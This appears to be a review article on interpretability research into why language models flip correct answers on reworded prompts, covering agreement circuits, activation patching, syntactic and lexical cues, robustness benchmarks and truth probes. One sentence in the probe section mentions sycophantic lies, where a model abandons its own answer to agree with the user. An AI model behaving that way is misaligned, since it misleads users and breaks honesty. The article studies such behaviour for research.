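# Interpretability Methods for Explaining Language-Model Failures on Reworded Inputs

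## Surface cues, abstract structure and the parts of a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. If someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning, the correct answer stays the same, but the model's answer sometimes changes. A *flip* is a case in which the model gets the original prompt right and the reworded one wrong. Interpretability researchers look for the causes of such behaviour inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this work from testing that looks only at a model's answers, because interpretability researchers also study what the model has learned in training and how that leads to its behaviour.

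Whether rewording an input flips a model's correct answer depends largely on what the model relied on to produce that answer. It may have relied on a *surface cue*, a property of the wording, such as a particular word or word order, that correlates with the answer without determining it. Or it may have relied on *abstract structure*, a property such as "plural subject" that differently worded inputs share and that the model represents and uses in the same way for all of them. Rewording can easily remove a surface cue but should leave abstract structure intact.

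Subject-verb agreement in English is a convenient test case because the rule is simple and linguists agree on it. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

### From words to a prediction

A model first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The cut can differ between forms of the same verb: in the models that Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, studied, "admire" is one token and "admires" is two. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers* that keep adding to them. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's *hidden state*. (Much of the literature calls the running sequence of hidden states the "residual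 stream".)

Two kinds of *component* do the adding. An *attention head* moves information between tokens: it weighs up the current position and the earlier ones, and brings over information from the hidden states it weights most. An *MLP block* (for "multilayer perceptron") consists of thousands of simple units called neurons, and it works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. For a single token, the update at layer ℓ is a plain sum, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives as

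h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h is the hidden state and the other two terms are what the layer's heads and its MLP block contribute. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state of the final token and multiplies it by a large matrix, which produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This is *next-token prediction*, and training consists of adjusting the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Nobody writes a grammar rule into the model.

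Because each component adds its own term to the sum, a researcher can remove or replace one term and see how this affects the prediction.

In the example, the model has to predict the verb from the hidden state at "cabinet", the last token, but the subject's plural marking is three tokens earlier, at "keys". An MLP block can't move that information between tokens, so an attention head has to. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traces this route in Pythia-1b, a small open model with 128 attention heads across 16 layers. Ten neurons at the subject position respond strongly to plural nouns. One head then carries the number information to the end of the phrase, where eight more neurons adjust the scores of the singular and plural verbs. Five of those eight push towards the wrong verb, and disabling them makes the model more confident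 in the right one. This circuit accounts for most of the effect, though the researchers do not regard it as the model's complete mechanism.

Three terms come up often in this work. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. *Activation patching*, or patching for short, replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with one from another run to see whether the output changes. A *circuit*, such as the neurons and head just described, is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's performance on one task.

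### Two explanations of one correct verb

Suppose a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". Does it know which noun is the subject?

One rival explanation is that the model uses a nearest-noun cue, matching the verb to the closest noun before it. This works well in ordinary English, where the subject usually sits close to its verb. In this sentence the cue predicts "is", so a model that produces "are" can't be relying on it alone. But other shortcuts would also produce "are", such as matching the verb to the first noun or remembering that "keys" and "are" tend to occur near each other.

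Models use such shortcuts for part of their training. Michaelov and Arnett followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten separately trained copies of each size. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject, because "is" is the more frequent word. Then accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply, except where a singular noun stood between subject and verb. In the same period accuracy fell on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as would happen if the models matched the verb to the nearest noun. Performance improved on all sentence types only after that. Averaging the results over all sentence types hides most of these changes.

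The cue still affects finished models. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, measured eleven models' surprisal on sentences such as "The slogan on the poster(s) unsurprisingly was/were designed". Surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, so each extra bit means half the probability. With a singular subject and a singular "poster", the wrong verb was 7.2 bits more surprising than the right one. Changing "poster" to "posters" reduced that difference by about 2.3 bits, which means the wrong verb went from roughly 1/150 as probable as the right one to roughly 1/30. The subject still had the larger influence on the verb, but the irrelevant noun had a clear effect.

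This mistake doesn't prove that the models lack the grammatical rule, since people make it too. Speakers asked to complete "the key to the cabinets" often say "are", a 1991 finding that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) takes as its starting point. Few would say that those speakers don't know English agreement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, takes what it calls an "intermediate view" that models appear to use reusable mechanisms for some grammatical behaviours, but that these mechanisms still depend on word frequency and researchers only partly understand them. So a model may use both a cue and the structure, and researchers need to explain how much each contributes on a given input.

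### What each explanation predicts

Rewording is the most direct test. For example, "The cabinet keys" means much the same as "The keys to the cabinet", but the nouns are in the opposite order.

| Prompt | Nearest-noun cue | First-noun cue | Grammatical subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | is | are | are |
| The cabinet keys | are | is | are |
| The keys that open the cabinet | is | are | are |

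A model that relied only on the nearest noun would correctly choose a plural verb after "The cabinet keys" but switch to a singular verb after "The keys to the cabinet". One that relied on the first noun would switch from singular to plural. Only the grammatical subject predicts the same verb throughout. The table also shows that a badly chosen rewording is a weak test, since the first and third prompts differ by several words but neither noun cue's prediction changes between them.

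A second test replaces the nouns with invented ones, as in "The blickets to the dax". A model that relied on memories of particular words would have none for these, and might fall back on whichever verb is more common. A model that identifies the subject should still produce "are". However, the test leaves a surface cue in place, the final "-s" of "blickets". A model that judged the nearest noun by its ending could do the same with invented words, and would predict "is" because "dax" has no "-s".

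Most of the evidence comes from a milder version of the test, which uses real words in senseless combinations. For *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), researchers made nine nonsense variants of each test sentence by replacing every content word with a random one of the same grammatical type. The models, which used an older design than today's, remained highly accurate and did only slightly worse on the nonsense, according to the summary in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) reports a less favorable result for BERT, an early model of the current design. Both BERT and human participants made more agreement errors when the sentences were meaningless, especially when a noun that differed in number from the subject came before the verb, and the effect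 was larger for BERT. This suggests that BERT relies partly on familiar word combinations. Since all of the nouns in these studies are real, a model could also have learned the number of each one separately, a possibility that only a test with invented words would rule out.

The third test copies the model's internal signal for "singular" from a run on "The key to the cabinet" into a run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model uses the same signal for grammatical number everywhere, its predicted verb should shift from "are" towards "is", and the same swap should work in other wordings. If the model has memorised each wording separately, a signal from one sentence should have little or no effect in another.

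Yao and colleagues did this with their 18 neurons and one head. They measured the gap in log probability between the verb that fits the original sentence and the verb that fits its counterpart. The gap starts at +3.48, and changing the subject itself would bring it to −3.48. The swap brought it to −2.29, which is 83% of the way. They repeated the swap in six altered versions of the sentence, such as ones with an added adjective or an opening phrase. In five of them, the swap covered between 81% and 88% of the distance.

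The exception was an adverb placed after the second noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet usually". In this case the swap covered only 42%, too little to reverse the verb's number. The model still made the verb agree correctly in these sentences, so something outside the circuit must have produced much of the agreement. The researchers suspect that the final eight neurons mainly handle verbs that directly follow a noun phrase. A mechanism can therefore work across most rewordings and still depend on one feature of the wording.

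### One causal factor behind many inputs

A criterion that the philosopher Martin Davies worked out in 1990 helps explain why the swap test should count for more than a long list of correct answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. Davies wanted "tacit knowledge" of a rule to require more than behaviour that happens to fit the rule, but less than a rule written out explicitly in the system. His main requirement is that when a set of inputs and outputs follows a common pattern, the system has tacit knowledge of the pattern only if it contains, in Davies's words, "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" for all of them.

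Budding illustrates this with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions. Two versions of the network give the same answers. In one, a shared internal process produces "Paris" for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower. In the other, the network has memorised each prompt and its answer separately. Intervening on the shared process changes the output for all the Eiffel Tower prompts, whereas intervening on a memorised pair changes only that pair. For subject-verb agreement, the criterion requires a single factor for "plural subject" that handles "The keys to the cabinet", "The cabinet keys" and other phrasings, so that changing the factor changes the verb in all of them.

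Correct behaviour can't establish this, because more than one internal arrangement can produce the same behaviour. Budding gives the example of a classifier that tells cats from dogs. It may use pointed ears or slitted pupils, and as long as the two features occur together, its answers fit both rules equally well. A dog with slitted pupils would separate the two rules, much as "The keys to the cabinet" separates the subject from the nearest noun. Such test items can help, but they only exclude shortcuts that someone thought of, and they don't locate the mechanism. The problem also arises in practice with grammar benchmarks. Michaelov and Arnett point out that a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from just the four before it, scores well above chance on several parts of BLiMP, a widely used test made of *minimal pairs* (inputs that differ only in the property under study).

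A common factor is always common relative to some pattern, which could be superficial. For example, a model with a single internal signal for the number of the nearest noun would pass an intervention test on sentences like "The keys are", where the nearest noun is the subject. To count as abstract structure here, the factor has to track the subject's number even in sentences where the nearest noun is not the subject.

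Davies himself doubted that neural networks could qualify. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may share no identical property that could trigger the same process. Budding replies that identity is too strict a demand, and that it is enough if similar inputs have nearby vectors in the model and go through the same processing from there. That seems reasonable, although it turns a yes-or-no criterion into a matter of degree. Figures like 83% and 42% fit a graded criterion better.

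Some evidence for a common factor comes from comparing languages. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) used only English sentences to find a direction for subject number in the hidden states of the model Gemma 2B. Adding that direction while the model processed Spanish sentences flipped singular verbs to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse. Few surface cues could carry over from English to Spanish. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 languages and found that the same attention heads tend to matter for agreement across languages whose verbs change with the subject. This evidence is broader but weaker, because a model can use the same head for two languages without sending the same signal through it.

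### Jaccard overlap

If differently worded inputs share a causal factor, the circuits found for each wording should share parts. Researchers usually measure this with the *Jaccard overlap* (intersection over union), which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets combined. For example, if two circuits have 200 connections each and share 150, they contain 200 + 200 − 150 = 250 different connections in total. Their overlap is 150/250 = 0.6, even though each circuit shares three quarters of its connections with the other.

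Differences in size lower the score further. A circuit of 50 connections that lies entirely inside one of 200 has an overlap of 50/200 = 0.25. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), the agreement circuit contained on average 0.71% of a model's connections, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. Circuits of these sizes could score at most 0.24, even if the smaller lay entirely inside the larger. The typical overlap between circuits for two different grammatical tasks was 0.15.

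Circuits for variants of a single task overlap more. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and the kind of variation. A low overlap between two wordings is weak evidence that the model handles them with separate mechanisms, because circuits for the same task can also differ widely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found pairs of circuits for one task that shared only 4% to 6% of their connections, though they shared around half to two thirds of their components. Stronger evidence would require swapping activations between the two wordings.

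## How models fail when inputs are reworded

An *input perturbation* is a controlled change to a prompt. It preserves meaning if the correct answer should stay the same. A *paraphrase* is a meaning-preserving perturbation that changes words, sentence structure or both. The amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean the same thing but share no words. Deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

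Meaning and syntax can also change separately. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with variants of the question "Where is Paris located?"

| Change | Example | Meaning | Syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | kept | kept |
| Restructuring | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | kept | changed |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | broken | kept |
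| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | broken | kept |

A model that uses the meaning of the question should answer "France" to the top two versions but has no reason to do so for the bottom two. If it also answers "France" to the broken versions, its correct answers may not have depended on meaning.

### Sentence patterns as cues

Shaib and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate sentence patterns with subject areas. They describe these patterns as *syntactic templates*, which are frequent sequences of part-of-speech tags such as "adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle". If a template is much more common in geography questions than in the training data as a whole, it becomes a surface cue for geography. A model that relied on that cue might answer "France" to a question about food in Paris, just because the question uses a template common in geography questions.

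To test whether models pick up such cues, the researchers built a dataset in which the association was perfect. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a collection of Wikipedia facts, covering 17 relations (country, occupation, genre and so on) in four subject areas. Each relation had its own template. For "country" it was "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The wording is deliberately vague so that no single word reveals the relation. They then trained the open OLMo 2 models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 21,606 of these sentences.

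The test used the exact training wording and the four kinds of change in the table above. In-domain prompts combined a pair with its own relation's template. Cross-domain prompts combined it with another relation's template, for instance a country pair with the template for genre. The 13-billion-parameter Instruct model, a version trained to follow instructions, had these accuracies:

| Prompt | In-domain | Cross-domain |
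|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Restructuring | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The country and genre sentences mean nearly the same thing, so the drop from 0.94 to 0.40 must come largely from their form. Larger models did better on restructured prompts in-domain (0.53, 0.75 and 0.84, from smallest to largest). But the cross-domain drop on exact wording was about as large in the biggest model as in the smallest.

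The antonym result makes it less certain than Shaib and colleagues conclude that syntax can override meaning. One of their antonym prompts, "X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with Y", may not reverse the original meaning, because to lack a detachment from something is more or less to be attached to it. The template also can't be enough alone, since the random-word prompts have the same template as the exact ones, yet accuracy on them was only 0.13. The template seems to lead to correct answers only when the words around it make some sense.

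The dataset is also unusual because only the form of the sentence hints at which relation the prompt asks for. Ontario, for example, has a capital, a country and a continent, and a vague sentence doesn't specify which one to name. The experiment shows that models readily learn a link between template and subject area when the data contain one, but it doesn't show how strong a link ordinary training data create.

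A model that had memorised that Paris goes with France would answer correctly in every row and both columns of the table, whatever the wording. The OLMo results don't fit this pattern, but Llama 4 Maverick's do on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy was 0.84 in-domain and 0.81 cross-domain with synonyms in the instruction, and 0.60 and 0.56 with random words. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as memorisation, but the model could also have worked out the task from the two sentences and largely ignored the garbled instruction, which would produce the same numbers.

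Shaib and colleagues had to guess which templates were in-domain for such ready-made models. They counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. This method is somewhat circular, because a template that merely has confusing wording can end up in the cross-domain group, and a version of it with synonyms will probably cause errors too. GPT-4o-mini's fall from 1.00 to 0.44 on synonym prompts in a sentiment task is therefore weak evidence of a template cue. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm what those models were trained on.

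### Familiar words

Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, looked at words instead of sentence patterns. They used four open models from the OLMo and Pythia families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, because the training data of these models are public and searchable. For every sequence of seven tokens in a test item, they counted its occurrences in the training data and turned the count into a popularity score from 1 to 10 (its decile among all the counts). An item's popularity is the average over its sequences:

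IPS(x) = (1/|G|) Σ popularity(g)

where G is the set of seven-token sequences in item x and the sum runs over each sequence g in G. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, accuracy differed by up to 20% between popular and unpopular items. On grammar tests, popularity made little difference.

The researchers then replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. Accuracy fell for every model on every task. OLMo 7B dropped from 79.2% to 64.6% on PIQA and from 89.7% to 76.0% on subject-verb agreement. Both tests offer two options, so guessing would score 50%. The model therefore lost half of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and about a third on agreement. Ruzzetti and colleagues emphasise that the grammar tasks suffered less, but losing a third is still a large drop, given that the agreement rule doesn't depend on which noun is the subject.

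Less familiar wording could plausibly explain the flips on COPA, a test of cause and effect, where the items that OLMo 7B flipped on fell in popularity from 8.46 to 2.87. For agreement, popularity fell only from 1.52 to 1.34, on a scale that starts at 1. Nearly all of those seven-token sequences were rare to begin with, so their popularity can hardly explain the errors, though the popularity of single words or shorter combinations might. Some substitutions may also have been poor. Wahle points out that "financial institute" can replace "bank" in a sentence about depositing money but not in one about mooring a boat. A small language model classified 94.67% of a sample of sentence pairs as having the same meaning, but sentences that keep their meaning can still be awkward or ungrammatical.

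Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the test items outright. They gave each model the first half of an item to see if it would reproduce the rest, and measured the probability the model assigned to the item. Neither kind of score predicted which answers would be correct better than always assuming the more common outcome. So a model can depend on familiar wording without being able to reproduce it.

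### Instructions for invented languages

These studies do not show that models only ever match surface patterns. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested that claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* by asking models for output that goes against familiar patterns. They described rules for invented languages without giving examples, then collected 50 responses per rule from GPT-4o, Qwen3 (with and without a reasoning mode), OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

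One group of prompts involved pairs of letters that are rare in English. The median share of rare pairs was 0% when GPT-4o wrote an ordinary story and 0.2% when the prompt listed the pairs but still asked for ordinary English. It rose to 57% when the prompt introduced the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. Copying from the prompt can't explain this increase, because the last two prompts both contained the list. Llama, which had no instruction training, was the only model whose output did not differ reliably between those two prompts.

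Translating between two invented languages was harder. In one, "-qw" marked the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marked the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were. In a second version, the answer consisted mostly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3 with reasoning reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and sometimes got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

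This is good evidence that some models can follow a rule by its meaning when surface patterns don't help. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that this ability exists, and a few clear successes are enough to support that. The results don't show that models use meaning when an easier cue is available, as in the other two studies. The steep decline on digits and punctuation is even consistent with models depending on familiar forms. But tokenization may explain part of the decline, since the rules with the lowest scores were roughly those whose answers split into the most tokens.

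### How much rewording affects recent models

All of these experiments used models that are now old or small. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, but more recent figures are much lower.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two leading models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Both models have since had several successors. The largest drop in accuracy among three kinds of paraphrase averaged 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Typos and other word-level noise reduced accuracy more, by 6.49 and 9.32 points respectively. However, another model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that this may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

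The effect is similarly small for a large model on newer mathematics problems. In *Magenta* (2026), paraphrasing the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics contest, lowered the accuracy of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem. The 7-billion-parameter version solved three fewer problems after paraphrasing.

Small changes in accuracy can still hide many flips. If ten answers out of a hundred go from right to wrong and another ten go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore defines the flip rate as a conditional probability,

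P(wrong after paraphrase | right on the original)

and measures recoveries separately. The distinction matters in practice. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides and found no detectable change in accuracy under paraphrase, yet between 8% and 23% of the answers changed.

Some flips would have happened without any rewording, because a model's output often varies from run to run. *SCHEDBench* (2026), which measures how often models break the constraints of a scheduling problem, compared the effect of paraphrase with the variation between random seeds. Only Llama 4 Maverick clearly exceeded it. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they can't separate the two. They split the variance in correctness as follows:

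total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The second term covers the different versions of one question and made up more than a quarter of the total for the commercial models. It includes random variation and every kind of perturbation, so it is an upper limit on how much wording contributes.

Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent failures on reworded inputs. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reduced the average loss from word-level noise only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested vision-language models that score behaviour against an instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to the instruction's wording but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to it.

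Wording still affects the output of later models. In *AlienBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra described a creature from another planet in response to six versions of the request. Mean novelty scores for the six versions ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra. The task has no correct answer and the versions differ slightly in meaning (one specifies that the creature "evolved"), so these differences aren't flips. With ten responses per version, some of the spread is probably due to chance.

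### Typed paraphrases as controlled inputs

If rewording an input consistently flips a model's answer over repeated runs, the cause could be an unfamiliar synonym, an unusual template or a word order that makes the nearest noun a misleading cue. An ordinary paraphrase changes several of these at once. Changing "The keys to the cabinet" to "The cabinet keys" reverses the nouns, shortens the phrase and removes a preposition, so a wrong verb afterwards wouldn't show which change caused it.

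Wahle proposes labelling paraphrases by the linguistic operation that produces them, such as replacing a word or turning an active sentence into a passive one, and using pairs that differ in a single operation as inputs for interpretability work. Researchers would train probes and sparse autoencoders (networks that produce *sparse features*, more readable units for describing hidden states) on these pairs, and look for attention heads and MLP blocks that respond to the operation. They would then use activation patching to test whether those components are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. A successful intervention should disrupt that behaviour and leave others unchanged.

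Some of the operations on Wahle's list, such as negation, change the meaning. They can serve as controls, because adding "not" should change a model's internal answer, while making the sentence passive should not. Wahle has so far applied the paraphrase types only to prompts, testing five models on 120 tasks without examining their internals. Changes to vocabulary and word forms tended to raise accuracy, while other paraphrases of the same prompt lowered it drastically.

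Researchers need to check that each reworded prompt keeps the meaning of the original. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 prompts, and 262 were kept after two other models independently judged the results. Had the rest been included, some correct changes of answer could have been counted as failures. When the meaning is preserved, the pattern of failures can at least narrow the search for a cause. For example, if a model fails on the passive version of a sentence but handles synonyms, researchers have a reason to start with the components that track word order.

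## Probes and their dependence on wording

A probe is the simplest way to check whether a model's hidden states still carry a piece of information after someone rewords the input. If a probe fails on the reworded version, either the model has lost the information or the probe relies on the wrong part of the hidden state. Much of the work on this problem concerns probes that predict whether a statement is true or an answer is correct.

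### How researchers train and test a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used a typical probing procedure in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, through Llama 3.1 8B. For each statement, they saved each layer's hidden state at the last token, where attention can have gathered information from the whole statement. They trained a separate probe for each layer on 1,116 of the statements and tested it on the other 478. They kept the model's weights fixed.

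Their probe is a logistic regression:

P(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state in the training set, and w is a vector with one weight for each number in h. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities close to 1 and false ones close to 0. The vector w is the probe's *direction*, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probability of "true".

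A *mass-mean probe*, or difference-of-means probe, gets its direction by simple subtraction:

direction = mean of class 1 − mean of class 0

score(h) = direction · (h − midpoint of the two means)

A positive score means class 1. Mass-mean probes are cruder than logistic regression but often nearly as good. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on nine models, using hidden states from correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. The mass-mean probes reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.91 and the logistic probes 0.75 to 0.94. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that almost always ranks the incorrect answer higher gives a value near 0.

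### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for meaning and one for wording. (In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096, and none of them has a label.) Suppose also that, by accident, all the class-1 training sentences have one kind of phrasing and all the class-0 sentences another. The class means are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the mass-mean direction is

(1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

The midpoint is (0, 0), so the score is 2 × meaning + 4 × wording.

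| Item | Hidden state | Score | Probe's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, usual wording | (1, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 1 |
| Class 0, usual wording | (−1, −2) | −2 − 8 = −10 | 0 |
| Class 1, reworded | (1, −2) | 2 − 8 = −6 | 0 (wrong) |

The probe gives wording twice the weight of meaning because the training classes are twice as far apart on the wording axis. The reworded item's meaning coordinate is still 1, so the model still encodes its meaning, and a probe with the direction (1, 0) would classify all three items correctly.

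Other training methods have the same weakness. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyzes probes that place their boundary as far as possible from both classes. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that such a probe gives some weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features predict the label perfectly. This won't show in the test score if the test set has the same accidental correlation. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on such correlated features.

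Varying the wording fixes the problem in the example. If each class contained both phrasings equally often, the class means would be (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the direction would be (2, 0). The reworded item would then score +2.

Poulis and colleagues found that a probe's scores can reverse when a statement is negated. From layer 4 onwards, their probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Perhaps these layers encode only whether the city and the country belong together, so the probes score true "is not in" statements as false. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Negation changes the meaning, so this isn't a failure under paraphrase, but it shows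 that a probe can get nearly every item wrong while the hidden states still separate the classes.

The text around a statement also affects the probe direction. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before the simpler factual statements, the new probe directions were almost at right angles to the directions found without it. Different wordings of the question produced very similar directions, so the presence of a question changed the direction much more than its phrasing did.

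### Does a worse probe mean worse knowledge?

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, concluded that models' knowledge itself depends on superficial resemblance to their training data. They tested ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on four datasets of true and false statements or right and wrong answers. They altered the text in five ways:

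- one to five random typos
- a stray punctuation mark every 5 to 25 characters
- "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true

They then measured how well they could separate true from false in three ways. Two were probes, one linear and the other a small neural network. The third, called P(True), uses the model's output instead: the model gets a multiple-choice question about whether the statement is correct, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two answer letters. As a measure of how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used its *perplexity*, which is higher when the model finds the text harder to predict:

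perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token)

On the original simple statements, all three methods reached an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. AUC fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the decline was about as steep when the researchers kept only questions the model answered correctly in an ordinary test.

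The results varied a lot between models. With the neural-network probe on the simple statements, the slope was −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only −0.07 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which is about zero given its margin of error. These slopes are hard to compare, though, because a model whose perplexity rises only slightly gets a steeper slope for the same loss of AUC. Translation lowered AUC considerably without measurably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the only cause of the drop.

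Some of the decline in AUC is probably in the model, and not only in a poor fit between the probe's direction and the altered text, as the worked example might suggest. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of the data, so the direction could adapt. P(True), which has no trained direction, also fell.

Still, the probes could have missed information that was there. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer using the original text and kept it for the altered text, but a model piecing together misspelled words may only work out whether a statement is true a few layers later. They also used only the last token, and Yoda word order changes which word comes last. Some alterations may even have removed the information from the text. A typo can make a city's name unrecognisable, and a model's failure to recognise it is weak evidence about what the model knows.

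None of the alterations is an ordinary paraphrase either. Haller and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that it is hard to automatically produce paraphrases that keep the meaning and are also unfamiliar enough. Their results show that noise and odd phrasing make truth harder to read at a fixed layer and position, but not whether fluent rewording does the same. Their retrained probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, which supports the view that earlier failures on negation came from the probes.

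In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against blaming the model when a probe fails on new data. They trained probes in Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth, such as facts about the world, logical inferences and facts about fictional characters. Each probe worked on the other four kinds but scored an AUC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. Yet one probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe, so a shared direction existed, but the narrower training sets hadn't been enough to find it. Poulis and colleagues likewise found that a probe trained on statements that count two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82.

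A probe that succeeds after retraining can also mislead. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers. The AUC was between 0.18 and 0.47, but retraining on HaluEval raised it to 0.99. They concluded that the signal for correctness had been present all along, but in a different direction. However, probes on GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, also reached 0.98 on HaluEval after retraining, but only 0.58 and 0.55 on two other question sets. GPT-2 seems unlikely to have enough factual knowledge to explain the HaluEval score, so the retrained probes may have picked up a surface cue that separates correct from incorrect answers in that dataset.

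### Probes on paraphrased questions and answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, tested a probe on ordinary paraphrases and reported a large drop in performance. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and one on plausible wrong answers, then trained a logistic probe to distinguish the hidden states of the two versions. At the best layer, the probe's AUC was at least 0.9997 for every model. When Zolfaghari applied the same direction, without retraining, to 106 questions at each of three levels of paraphrase (synonyms, restructured sentences, and translation into another language and back), the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

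Zolfaghari takes this to mean that the direction depends heavily on the surface phrasing of the questions. But the same direction had an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU exam questions in subjects such as chemistry and world history. A direction tied to phrasing would be unlikely to work on entirely different questions but fail when a few words are replaced with synonyms. The three levels of paraphrase also reduced performance almost equally, although synonyms change a sentence much less than restructuring does.

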